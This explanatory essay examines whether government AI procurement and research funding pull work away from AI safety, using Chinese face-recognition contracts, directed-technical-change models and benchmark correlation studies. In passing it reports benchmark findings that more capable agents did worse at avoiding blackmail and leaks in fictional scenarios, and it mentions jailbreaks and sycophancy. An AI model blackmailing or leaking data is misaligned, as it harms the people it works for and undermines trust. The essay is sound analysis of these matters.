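# How Government Demand Affects the Balance Between AI Capability and AI Safety Research

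## The question and the terms it needs

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, pay for research on them and give suppliers access to data. State demand means what governments are willing to pay for, as shown in purchase contracts, research contracts and grants, and their conditions. One worry is that this demand draws researchers towards making AI systems more capable and away from making them safer. The worry centres on interpretability and robustness. Interpretability is research on explaining why an AI system produced a given output or what happens inside it. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under unusual or hostile inputs.

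Two orders for face recognition show how much government demand can vary. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes a contract that a municipal police department in China's Heilongjiang province signed with an AI firm on 29 August 2018. The firm had to supply a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Within two years, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, was paying for work on explaining the results of face matchers, which take a photograph and return the most similar people in a gallery. An examiner may well want to know why the matcher ranked one person above another who looks much the same.

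*Explainable Face Recognition* (2020), which came out of the IARPA contract, offers a way to test answers to that question. The researchers made near-doubles of faces by altering one region at a time, such as the nose or eyebrows, and checked whether an explanation method could identify the altered region. On one matcher, with false alarms held to 1 per cent, their best new method succeeded in 44 per cent of cases, compared with at most 17 per cent for the older methods.

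The two purchases are not fully comparable, since the police bought a working product and IARPA bought research. A buyer who wanted a finished product that explains its decisions would need a specification, and *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (2020) comes close to one. Under its principles, a system gives evidence or a reason for every decision in a form its users understand, and makes decisions only under the conditions its designers built and tested it for. A demand for reasons alone would be easy to meet, because the reasons would not have to be correct or even make sense.

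### How a state reaches researchers

The most familiar way government demand affects research is through public procurement, the buying of goods and services by government bodies. Procurement promises revenue to firms that can deliver, so they assign engineers to the work. Those engineers may be new hires or may come from other projects. Economists say government spending "crowds in" firms' other research when it increases that research, and "crowds out" that research when it displaces it.

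Research contracts and grants pay for the work itself, before any product exists. They can therefore support work in areas where no customer is buying yet, as was roughly the case for explainable face matching when IARPA funded it.

Access to data is the least visible channel. The Heilongjiang order gave the supplier access to a very large number of face images, and a firm can reuse such images, or an algorithm trained on them, in products for shops. In the United States, Biometric Update's *Milwaukee police debate trading biometric data for Biometrica facial recognition* reports that in April 2025 the city's police department was considering giving a vendor access to 2.5 million mugshots in exchange for face recognition. Such data probably helps research on accuracy more than research on explanations. More faces make a matcher more accurate, whereas the IARPA-funded team built its whole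 test of explanations from 561 photographs, though the matchers it tested had needed far more.

Finally, a buyer can set conditions of sale, such as a test the product must pass, a document the supplier must provide or a use the contract prohibits. A supplier that wants the contract must do the work needed to meet these conditions, and may use the results in products it sells to other customers.

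A government contract can affect a firm through several channels at once. Beraja and colleagues point out that it may also bring capital, reputation and political connections, which makes it hard to tell which of these changed the firm's research.

### Direction, share and amount

The rate of innovation is how much research people do in total, and its direction is which problems they work on. A state that doubles its orders for face recognition may raise the rate, change the direction, or do both.

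A fall in safety's share of research is also different from a fall in its amount. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 10 of them working on safety, and state money brings in another 100, of whom 5 work on safety. Safety's share drops from 10 to 7.5 per cent, but the number of safety researchers rises by half. Now suppose instead that nobody new arrives and 5 of the original 10 leave safety for a police contract. The share drops to 5 per cent and the number of safety researchers halves. Someone who thinks the hazards of AI grow with its abilities might worry about both cases, since a safety effort that grows more slowly than the rest of the field could still be falling behind.

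### Three claims in one sentence

"State demand pulls research away from safety" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that government demand affects research is causal. A firm that wins a police contract and then releases more surveillance software may have already been planning to do so, and the police may have picked it for that reason. A convincing test compares the winner with a similar firm that did not win, or that won a different kind of contract, before and after the award. It must also examine what the firms worked on, because a count of products measures the rate of research but gives little evidence of its direction.

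The claim that governments ask for capability more than for safety is about the content of their demand, so researchers can settle it without causal inference by sorting contract texts, calls for proposals and budgets under a fixed rule. The comparison with private customers complicates the claim, because they may ask for even less safety. In that case, a government that asks for a little could be raising the average.

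The claim that safety research shrinks as a result is the hardest of the three to show. It requires a count of safety work over time and some reason to think the count would have been higher without the state's orders. The other two claims can be true while this one is false. States could shift a great deal of research and ask only for capability, yet leave the amount of safety research unchanged, if their money drew in people who would otherwise have worked outside AI. A loss is more likely if researchers are scarce and both kinds of work compete for them.

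### Where capability and safety overlap

All three claims assume that an observer can tell safety research from capability research. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them in specific conditions. It calls a system safe if the system is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Capability research, then, is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, and safety research is work meant to make them less likely to cause harm.

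Interpretability and robustness are only part of the safety field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the field into robustness, monitoring (spotting misuse or hidden behaviour), alignment (making the system itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the system's surroundings). A second grouping in the paper lists transparency, which is closely related to interpretability, as a separate category.

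A single piece of research can improve both capability and safety, which makes the two hard to separate. Training a model first on a large, general body of data makes it more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves several measures of robustness. Conversely, developers often present training on users' preferences as safety work, but users prefer cleverer assistants, so this training tends to make assistants cleverer too. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such a side effect a "capabilities externality". A more capable model can also be less safe. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI language models. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge but may still be less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

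### The Safetywashing study and its successors

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to measure the size of the overlap using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put them on a common scale in a table *B* with one row per model. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

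Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with every safety scale set so that higher meant safer. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100 per cent when the orders are identical and −100 per cent when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, and the team treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-labelling test, as the capability score.

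| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult natural photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Sentences chosen to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
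| Match between confidence and accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Resisting tiny hostile changes to images | PGD | −41.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. They called the resulting risk "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a bigger model, scores higher on such a benchmark and advertises the gain as progress on safety.

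The study's results on robustness, one of the two lines of work at issue here, are mixed. Models with more general ability coped better with odd photographs and awkward sentences, but they were not better at resisting deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards. Results can depend as much on the measure as on the subject. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, had a 20.1 per cent correlation with general ability by one measure and a 95.5 per cent correlation by the Brier score, whose formula includes accuracy. The study has no results on interpretability, the other line of work, because the team left out transparency, among other areas, for lack of well-established benchmarks.

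The correlations are also limited as evidence about research effort because they compare finished models. A developer with more money may buy both more computing power and more safety training, and the two scores would then rise together even if the two kinds of work had nothing in common.

Those models are now old, but later work with newer ones mostly supports the general finding and changes some details. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. Bias tests now look less independent of capability than they did in 2024, when Ren and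 colleagues judged most of the ones they tried to be fairly independent. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, works more like a reasoning test. Refusing harmful requests looked more like a separate quality, and models that refused more of them also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

For agents, meaning systems that act through software tools, the answer again depends on what one measures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models from 2024 and 2025 on two knowledge exams and several tests of behaviour. Models that scored higher on the exams tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and each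 model ran only once per test. There is also some evidence that safety training helps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that such training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general capability gains would predict.

### Safety that a buyer gets without asking

Because of this overlap, a state that wants a product to work may pay for some safety research without meaning to. A police force whose face-matching software fails in bad light will want that fixed, and the engineers who fix it are doing robustness work, even if the contract doesn't call it that.

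Something similar happened in the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part, describe its aim in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. People could not use the best models in critical work because nobody could follow their decisions, and DARPA wanted to make those models usable without losing performance. The team trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person, then built a tool to explain its moves. The tool produced nonsense. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent, so they tested it by removing enemies, moving the player and marking parts of the board as already visited. Each time, the score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had learned no general rule for the tool to explain. The team went on to compare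 how well different training methods coped with unfamiliar versions of several games, so a programme intended to produce explanations also produced a study of robustness.

Such incidental benefits have limits. Bengio and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is consistent performance under the conditions a system's designers had in mind, from robustness, which covers a much wider range of conditions, including deliberate attack. A buyer notices unreliability within weeks, but may not notice a weakness to attack until somebody exploits it. Interpretability has a similar divide between explaining a system's choices from outside and understanding its internal workings. The DARPA team's explanations helped players judge when to rely on the agent, but they came from a separate model of its choices as seen from outside. An operator can be content with such explanations and have no reason to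 pay anyone to study the agent's internal workings.

Asking for safety explicitly has its own pitfalls. Ren and colleagues warn that grant applicants have a motive to describe capability work as safety work. A safety score required in a contract can also mislead. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, and Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models on its headline measure. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with preset triggers, so a buyer who only requires a good score is mostly buying protection against known problems.

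Counting safety research by its label misses robustness work done as part of an ordinary product order and includes capability work labelled as safety. Some kinds of safety improve along with capability, and these would largely continue to improve even if the customer cared only about capability. If government demand does harm safety research, the effect should appear first in work that such a customer has little reason to fund, such as defences against deliberate attack and the study of what happens inside a model.

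## What economic models predict when the state is a large buyer

If a large customer pays for capability and never mentions safety, safety research may or may not shrink, depending on what other customers want and where the extra researchers come from. Economists study such questions with models of directed technical change, in which inventors choose what to work on according to the profit each line of work offers. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave these models their standard form in 2002, and he works through it in his lecture notes, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024). His examples are skilled and unskilled labour, and clean and dirty energy, but the same algebra applies with safety as technology 1 and capability as technology 2.

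### Prices, market size and substitution

In the model, firms make a final product from two goods. One relies on safety technology and the other on capability technology, and each needs people who work with that technology. An inventor who comes up with a new tool gets a permanent patent and sells the tool to everyone who makes the good in question. If V₁ and V₂ are the values of a safety patent and a capability patent, then

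V₂/V₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the two goods, L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of people who work with each technology, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is labour's share of the cost of either good. The first term is the price effect, which draws research towards technologies whose output is scarce and therefore expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which draws research towards technologies with more users.

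These effects often work against each other, because a technology with many users tends to produce plentiful, cheap output. Which of them wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, a number saying how easily one good can replace the other when relative prices change. Once prices have adjusted, the relative value of a patent is

V₂/V₁ = γ^(ε/σ) × (N₂/N₁)^(−1/σ) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ−1)/σ)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of inventions so far in each line, and γ is the weight buyers put on the capability good relative to the safety good. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups of workers is σ = 1 + (ε − 1)β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is. Because the exponent on N₂/N₁ is negative, each capability invention makes the next one a little less valuable, which keeps research from shifting entirely to one line.

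Inventors stop switching when a unit of research spending earns the same in both lines. Let η be the number of inventions that a unit of spending yields in capability, divided by the number it yields in safety. The balance then comes at

N₂/N₁ = η^σ × γ^ε × (L₂/L₁)^(σ−1)

If the number of people working with capability doubles and σ is 2, the ratio of capability inventions to safety inventions also doubles. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by 29 per cent, because buyers need both goods and the safety good is now scarcer.

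History has examples of both. During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut Britain's mills off from American cotton, so they turned to Indian cotton, and inventors patented many machines for spinning it. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) interprets the cotton case as a sign that market size dominated and the crop case as a sign that scarcity did.

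### Where a state order enters

The basic model has no government, but its existing terms can represent one. An order for finished systems adds to demand for the capability good, much as a rise in γ would. This shifts invention towards capability at any elasticity ε, but more when ε is high. A 10 per cent rise in γ raises N₂/N₁ by 21 per cent if ε is 2 and by 5 per cent if ε is 0.5. A state that hires analysts to work with AI raises L₂, which can shift invention either towards or away from capability. Research grants and free data raise η because they make capability research more productive.

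The equations also imply that in the long run, research spending divides between the two lines in the same ratio as total sales, regardless of who the buyers are. A state order for capability at first raises its price, which attracts inventors. Their new tools bring the price back to where it started, and private buyers return to their old mix of purchases. In the basic model, all research goes into capability until the new balance is reached. Real laboratories don't switch like that, but the short-run loss of safety research could well be larger than the long-run loss.

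### A worked example

In an invented example, private buyers spend 90 on capability and 10 on safety, and 100 researchers divide between the two in proportion to spending. The state then places an order worth 10.

| State's order | Total spending on capability and safety | Safety's share | Safety researchers if the workforce grows with spending | Safety researchers if the workforce stays at 100 |
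|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 and 10 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 10, all for capability | 100 and 10 | 9.1% | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10, with 1 for safety | 99 and 11 | 10% | 11 | 10 |
| 10, with 2 for safety | 98 and 12 | 10.9% | 12 | 10.9 |
| 10, all for capability, from a tax on the private buyers | 91 and 9 | 9% | 9 | 9 |

When the whole order is for capability, safety's share falls from 10 to 9.1 per cent. If the workforce grows in step with spending, all ten safety researchers stay in safety and ten new people work on capability. If the workforce cannot grow, roughly one in eleven safety researchers moves to capability. Experienced AI researchers take years to train, so the fixed-workforce case probably better describes the first year or two after a large order, and the growing-workforce case the following decade.

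The third and fourth rows show that the state avoids lowering safety's share if it cares about safety at least as much as private buyers do, even if that is not much. In the last row, the state pays for its order by taxing private buyers, who cut their capability and safety purchases by the same proportion. Safety's share falls even though the size of the workforce is fixed.

The size of the order also matters. An order of 1 would lower safety's share only to 9.9 per cent, so the effect depends a good deal on how much of AI companies' revenue comes from governments.

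### When buyers of capability need safety too

The example so far assumes that capability is useful without safety. Suppose instead that nine units of capability are worthless without one unit of safety, as might be true for a tax office that cannot use an assistant that leaks taxpayers' records. The office's 10 units of demand then split into 9 for capability and 1 for safety, even if its order doesn't mention safety. If the workforce grows, the number of safety researchers rises from 10 to 11.

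The contrast is sharper when the state supports research. Suppose it provides data that doubles the productivity of capability research (η), and the ratio of capability to safety research spending starts at 9 to 1. If σ is 2, the ratio rises to 18 to 1, and safety's share falls to 5.3 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 6.4 to 1, and safety's share rises to 13.6 per cent, because capability has become cheap and plentiful and a lack of safety now holds buyers back.

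The case that applies to AI probably depends on the kind of safety. Reliability seems to be something capability buyers need. They mostly do not need an understanding of a model's internal workings, and the people a product harms may not be its customers. Such safety is also hard to specify in a contract. The first calculation, which is the more worrying one, probably fits that kind of work better.

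### Why an early push can last

In the basic model a state order leaves no lasting mark. When the purchases end, there are too many capability inventions for the remaining demand, and all research goes into safety until the old ratio returns. Persistence requires a further assumption, that researchers build on earlier work in their own line. Acemoglu writes the growth of capability inventions as

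growth of N₂ = η₂ × N₂^((1+δ)/2) × N₁^((1−δ)/2) × S₂

where S₂ is the number of scientists working on capability and η₂ is their productivity. Safety has a matching equation. When δ is 0, past work in either line helps both equally. When δ is 1, past capability work helps only capability.

When one line of research gets ahead, the larger supply of its products lowers the reward for further work on it, but its next invention also becomes easier. If δσ is below 1, the first effect is stronger and research returns to a balance. If δσ is above 1, the second is stronger and all scientists end up in one line, usually the one that started well ahead. Acemoglu applies this to energy, where better solar panels do little for coal extraction and buyers can swap one source for the other. Without a change of policy, research stays with fossil fuels because they had the head start.

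A temporary state order can therefore have permanent effects, but only if the two lines are close enough for the order to change where research goes. If capability is already far ahead, research would have gone there anyway, so the order changes little.

A state's choice does seem to have tipped the balance in nuclear power. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recounts that heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But light-water reactors went into nuclear submarines, and private companies then developed the same design for civilian power stations. Other designs fell behind, and light-water reactors became the norm almost everywhere except Canada.

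The value of δ for AI is unsettled and may differ across kinds of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that the general training that makes models more accurate also improves some measures of robustness, which suggests a low δ for robustness work. Interpretability might be different, since each new kind of model can make older methods for studying models obsolete. That would be worse than the economic model allows for, because progress in capability would destroy knowledge in safety.

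### How far markets misdirect research without the state

All of this takes private demand as the starting point, but private demand may already favor the wrong technologies. *Distorted Innovation* gives several reasons. Some technologies harm people outside the sale, and prices don't reflect that harm. Some earn higher markups (prices further above cost), which attract inventors even when the public benefit is no greater. Researchers follow fashion and reputation, and Acemoglu suspects this has happened in AI, where many value matching human performance over building tools that help people. Markets also ignore effects on inequality, and firms can all settle on an inferior approach because the others have.

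He measures only the first two. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the markups and τ₁ and τ₂ are the uncounted harms, each as a fraction of what the technology adds to output, then the best ratio of technologies, divided by the ratio the market produces, is

[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

The exponent magnifies small distortions. When σ is 1.69 and δ is 0.23, the exponent is about 2.8, so an uncounted harm of 7 per cent means the best ratio is 18 per cent below the actual one.

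To estimate σ and δ, Acemoglu reanalysed data from three fields. In each, he used something that changed demand for one kind of technology, such as a rise in fuel prices. He got δ from how the flow of new patents or articles related to the existing stock, and σ from the flow's long-run response to the change in demand.

| | Automation | Health care | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies compared | Automation and other industrial technology | Cures and prevention | Fossil-fuel and clean |
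| Data | Patents, 66 countries, 1986–2015 | Medical articles, 279 diseases, 1990–2019 | Car patents, 3,412 firms, 1986–2005 |
| What changed demand | Ageing workforces | Burden of each disease | Fuel prices |
| δ | 0.23–0.24 | 0–0.07 | 0.14–0.19 |
| σ | 1.69–1.85 | 1.10–1.14 | 2.53–2.73 |
| Distortion assumed | Workers' losses when jobs go | Higher markups on cures | Carbon damage within the United States |
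| Best ratio as a share of the actual ratio | 79–82% | 43–45% | 44–57% |
| Loss of welfare | About 1% | 5–6% of health consumption | 2–3% |

Each column shows the ratio of the more harmful or more profitable technology to its alternative. By these estimates, the market produces too much automation, too many cures relative to prevention, and far too much fossil-fuel technology.

The results depend heavily on the assumed harms. When Acemoglu halved the assumed loss to workers, the best automation ratio rose to 91 per cent of the actual one and the welfare loss shrank to 0.2 per cent. When he counted carbon damage worldwide, the best amount of fossil-fuel research fell to almost nothing. The health figures have a further weakness, because he estimated σ from how research moves between diseases and then applied it to the choice between prevention and cure. He asks readers to treat all these results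 with "ample caution".

None of his estimates covers AI safety, but he estimated δσ to be below 1 in all three fields, so the effect of a temporary push would eventually fade. If capability and safety resemble those fields, continued state buying matters more than a single past purchase. Markups also matter for procurement, because in the paper inventors follow profit rather than sales. If the order in the worked example paid twice the usual margin, it would attract as much research as an order of 20 at the usual margin, and safety's share would drop to 8.3 per cent.

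One objection is that governments could be even worse than markets at choosing a direction for technology. Acemoglu agrees that this is a serious concern, so he concentrates on distortions that officials could measure without guessing which technology will succeed. His ideal planner cares about everyone's welfare, but a police force buying surveillance software has a narrower aim, and its orders might add to the distortion.

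### When the state pays in data

A police contract gives a supplier data as well as money. Beraja and colleagues had found that Chinese firms released more commercial software after winning contracts rich in government data. In a September 2020 draft, they built a directed technical change model around this data to study what the finding would mean for a whole economy.

In the model, firms make government software, commercial software and other products. The state taxes households and buys government software to produce surveillance, which generates data as a by-product. A firm can get this data only by winning a government contract, and can then reuse it in its commercial products. Firms without a contract have to buy private data, which comes from ordinary commerce.

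When the government provides more data, firms with contracts earn higher profits. This raises the return on research in general, so research spending and growth go up. Commercial software also becomes cheaper, and if buyers switch readily enough between software and other products, private research shifts towards software. Higher surveillance spending has the same effect as providing more data, so a state can end up running an industrial policy even if its only aim was surveillance.

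The draft includes two thought experiments. Both start from an economy that represents China, which grows 6 per cent a year and has equal numbers of commercial software products and other products.

| Change | Annual growth | Commercial software products per other product |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6% | 1 |
| Surveillance spending falls 40%, to match the US share of output | 4.7% | 0.84 |
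| Government data falls 57%, to match Germany's cameras per head | 4% | 0.76 |

Faster growth does not always leave households better off, because research and surveillance both use up resources that people could have consumed. In the main version of the model, welfare is highest when government purchases are 8 per cent of output, even if nobody values surveillance for its own sake. But if police data is a little less useful for commercial products than Beraja and colleagues inferred from the Chinese firms they studied, the best amount of surveillance is zero. Higher growth can also come with lower welfare if citizens value privacy or the state wants more surveillance than they do.

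These figures deserve less weight than the draft's firm-level evidence. Beraja and colleagues present them as illustrations because nobody has good estimates of several quantities in the model. They also assume that government work never takes engineers away from commercial work, which rules out one of the main ways a government contract could do harm. The journal version uses a simpler framework instead of the growth model.

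The draft does not divide software into capability and safety, so its "direction" means a shift towards software in general. But it does describe how the effects of state demand can outlast the contract, because a firm keeps what it learned from the data. If that data mostly improves accuracy, as seems likely for face images, the lasting benefit is to capability.

### Steering now or waiting to learn

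The energy version of the directed technical change model implies that a government that concludes research is heading the wrong way should use its purchases to redirect it at once, because every year of delay lets the leading technology pull further ahead. Acemoglu contrasts this with older climate models, in which the direction of research is fixed and the best carbon tax starts low and rises slowly.

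Gans is more cautious, mainly because nobody knows at the outset which technology will do harm. His model has two technology paths that are equally likely to be harmful, and people learn about harm mostly by using the technology. A regulator has no reason to favour either path until there is some sign of trouble. Time without an accident also lowers the estimated chance that a path is harmful. If that chance starts at one in two and each path serves half the economy, it falls to one in three after a first period without visible harm.

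Gans compares four responses once harm appears on one of the two paths. Banning research does worst. Banning use is better, a tax equal to the harm is at least as good as banning use, and making users and developers liable for actual damage is at least as good as the tax. Taxes and liability do well because they leave room for an improved version of the technology whose benefits exceed its harm. For the same reason, it is sometimes better to keep improving the leading technology until its benefits exceed its harm than to spread scientists more evenly across the two paths as insurance.

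The ranking holds for moderate harms. If the harm would exceed the benefits of even the most advanced version, the case for prohibition is stronger. Liability also works less well when the damage exceeds what those responsible can pay, which seriously limits its use for the worst AI accidents.

The disagreement is largely about whether a lead becomes hard to reverse before the harms become visible. Waiting for evidence seems reasonable for everyday failures, but much less so for weaknesses that stay hidden until someone attacks. Gans accepts that laboratory research can reveal harms before anyone uses a technology, and much work on robustness and interpretability does this. A government that wanted to wait for evidence would therefore still have a reason to pay for safety research, since that research would produce some of the evidence.

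The case for acting early also depends on whether the state can repair the damage afterwards. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study how to guide innovation towards better-paid jobs. They find that steering is worth more when social safety nets work badly. As technology lowers the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow up to a threshold and then decline, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Their subject is wages, but part of the reasoning applies to AI safety. A state can compensate a man whom the police arrested because of a false match, but it could not compensate anyone for a catastrophe, so the case for acting early is stronger for catastrophic risks.

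### Models in which safety competes for resources

Several economists treat safety as a separate research direction. None of the models found so far includes a state that buys AI, so their lessons for procurement are indirect.

The oldest models are about economic growth in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two of them, by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives while survival stays as valuable as ever, so under fairly standard assumptions society shifts research towards safety. That shift would work against any pull away from safety from state orders, though the models predict what a society should want, and a laboratory's customers may want something else. In *How Much Should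 We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

Newer models deal with AI companies directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on the size of the market. If state contracts work like extra resources, they would speed up the race without necessarily making it more dangerous.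 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a policy of "cautious public entry", in which the state joins the race as a developer.

A large contract might also work as a prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field when they race, and would take 69 months under a common limit on research. In the main scenario, most of the pressure to go faster comes from competition for the prize. A government that promised its business to whichever laboratory was ahead would presumably add to that pressure, even if it never bought any research. The figures describe an invented scenario with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so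 only the mechanism applies to real government contracts.

State purchases could even slow capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research (initially 50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and customers (45 per cent). If the state is simply another customer and chips are scarce, a larger state order must take computing power from other customers or from research, and capability research uses far more of it than safety research does. The constraint is the same as with a fixed workforce, but on chips instead of people. The slowdown would fade as the revenue paid for more chips.

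The same model suggests a limit to what a buyer could gain by paying for safety. Gan assumes that, at the starting split, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Quadrupling safety's share of computing power, from 5 to 20 per cent, then makes safety learning only one and a half times as fast.

In these models, the closest thing to government spending is a subsidy. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), competing developers divide their efforts between performance and safety, and a subsidy lowers what one of them pays for computing power. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the probability of disaster as close to zero as desired. A smaller subsidy usually makes everyone safer if it goes to a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often makes everyone less safe if that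 developer is only somewhat more worried.

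## Facial recognition contracts in China

The models do not establish whether government contracts change what AI firms make. China's facial recognition industry is a good place to check, because the finance ministry keeps a database of government purchases and firms must register new software with the industry ministry. Beraja and colleagues linked the two sets of records to test whether firms with access to more police data later released more products for private customers.

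### Matching contracts to software

A search of business databases found 7,837 face recognition firms, nearly every active one in China. They include specialists such as Yitu, hardware makers such as Hikvision and units of large technology companies such as Baidu. Governments at all levels signed about 3 million contracts between 2013 and 2019, including 28,023 public security contracts involving at least one of these firms. The buyers included police departments, border control and domestic security offices. Only 1,095 of the firms won a government contract of any kind.

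To measure output, the researchers counted new software and major upgrades in the industry ministry's register. They checked the register against the stock market prospectus of one large firm, Megvii, and found all 103 releases listed in the prospectus. They then labelled 13,000 products by intended customer by hand and trained a neural network to classify the rest. A system for monitoring traffic on main roads counted as government software, and a recognition system for shops counted as commercial. Products with no clear customer went into a general category.

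No record shows how much data each contract gave the supplier, so the researchers estimated it from surveillance cameras. For each prefecture, the level of local government below the province, they added up the high-resolution cameras that officials had bought by the date of the contract and divided by population. Contracts in prefectures above the median count as data-rich, and those below it as data-scarce. The researchers chose cameras per person because a dense network films the same face many times, which makes the footage more useful for training.

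### The triple-differences design

To separate the effect of the data from the other benefits of a contract, the researchers compared winners with other winners. Their triple-differences design compares output before and after a firm's first police contract, across firms, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. In slightly simplified notation, they estimated

yᵢₜ = Σₖ aₖDₖᵢₜ + Σₖ bₖDₖᵢₜRᵢ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

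Here yᵢₜ is the number of products firm *i* has released by half-year *t*. Dₖᵢₜ is 1 if *t* is *k* half-years from the firm's first contract and 0 otherwise, and Rᵢ is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. αₜ controls for anything that affected all firms at once, such as a national AI policy, γᵢ controls for fixed differences between firms, and εᵢₜ is the error. The aₖ show output before and after a data-scarce contract. The bₖ, which matter most here, show the extra output that came with a data-rich one.

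| Extra products three years after the first police contract | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|
| After a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Further increase if the contract was data-rich | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| After a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |

Beraja and colleagues put the further increase at 20.2 per cent for commercial software and 51.9 per cent for government software. The second percentage looks high, since winners had released an average of 7.8 government products before their first contract, and the further increase of 2.9 products is 37 per cent of that.

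The commercial estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. The estimate was 1.0 after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months, 0.8 after two years and 1.9 after three, so much of the result comes from the final year. The first row of the table is weaker evidence of causation than the second, because it depends on when firms won contracts, and a firm may win its first contract just as it is starting to grow.

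### Using police data twice

A firm can train a program on street video to follow a person from one camera to the next, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. The researchers describe this with a simple model of the firm, separate from their 2020 model of the whole economy. Commercial output C depends on government data G, private data P, other shareable inputs S, such as tools for managing large datasets, and inputs N that can do only one job at a time, such as engineers. Extra government data then changes commercial output by

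ΔC/ΔG = F_G + F_P × ΔP/ΔG + F_S × ΔS/ΔG + F_N × ΔN/ΔG

Each F is the output that one more unit of that input adds. The first term is the direct benefit of the data. The second is negative if the firm gathers less private data because it has police data. The third is positive if the firm gets better at handling data in general, and the fourth is negative if the contract takes engineers away from commercial work. The 1.9 products are the sum of all four terms.

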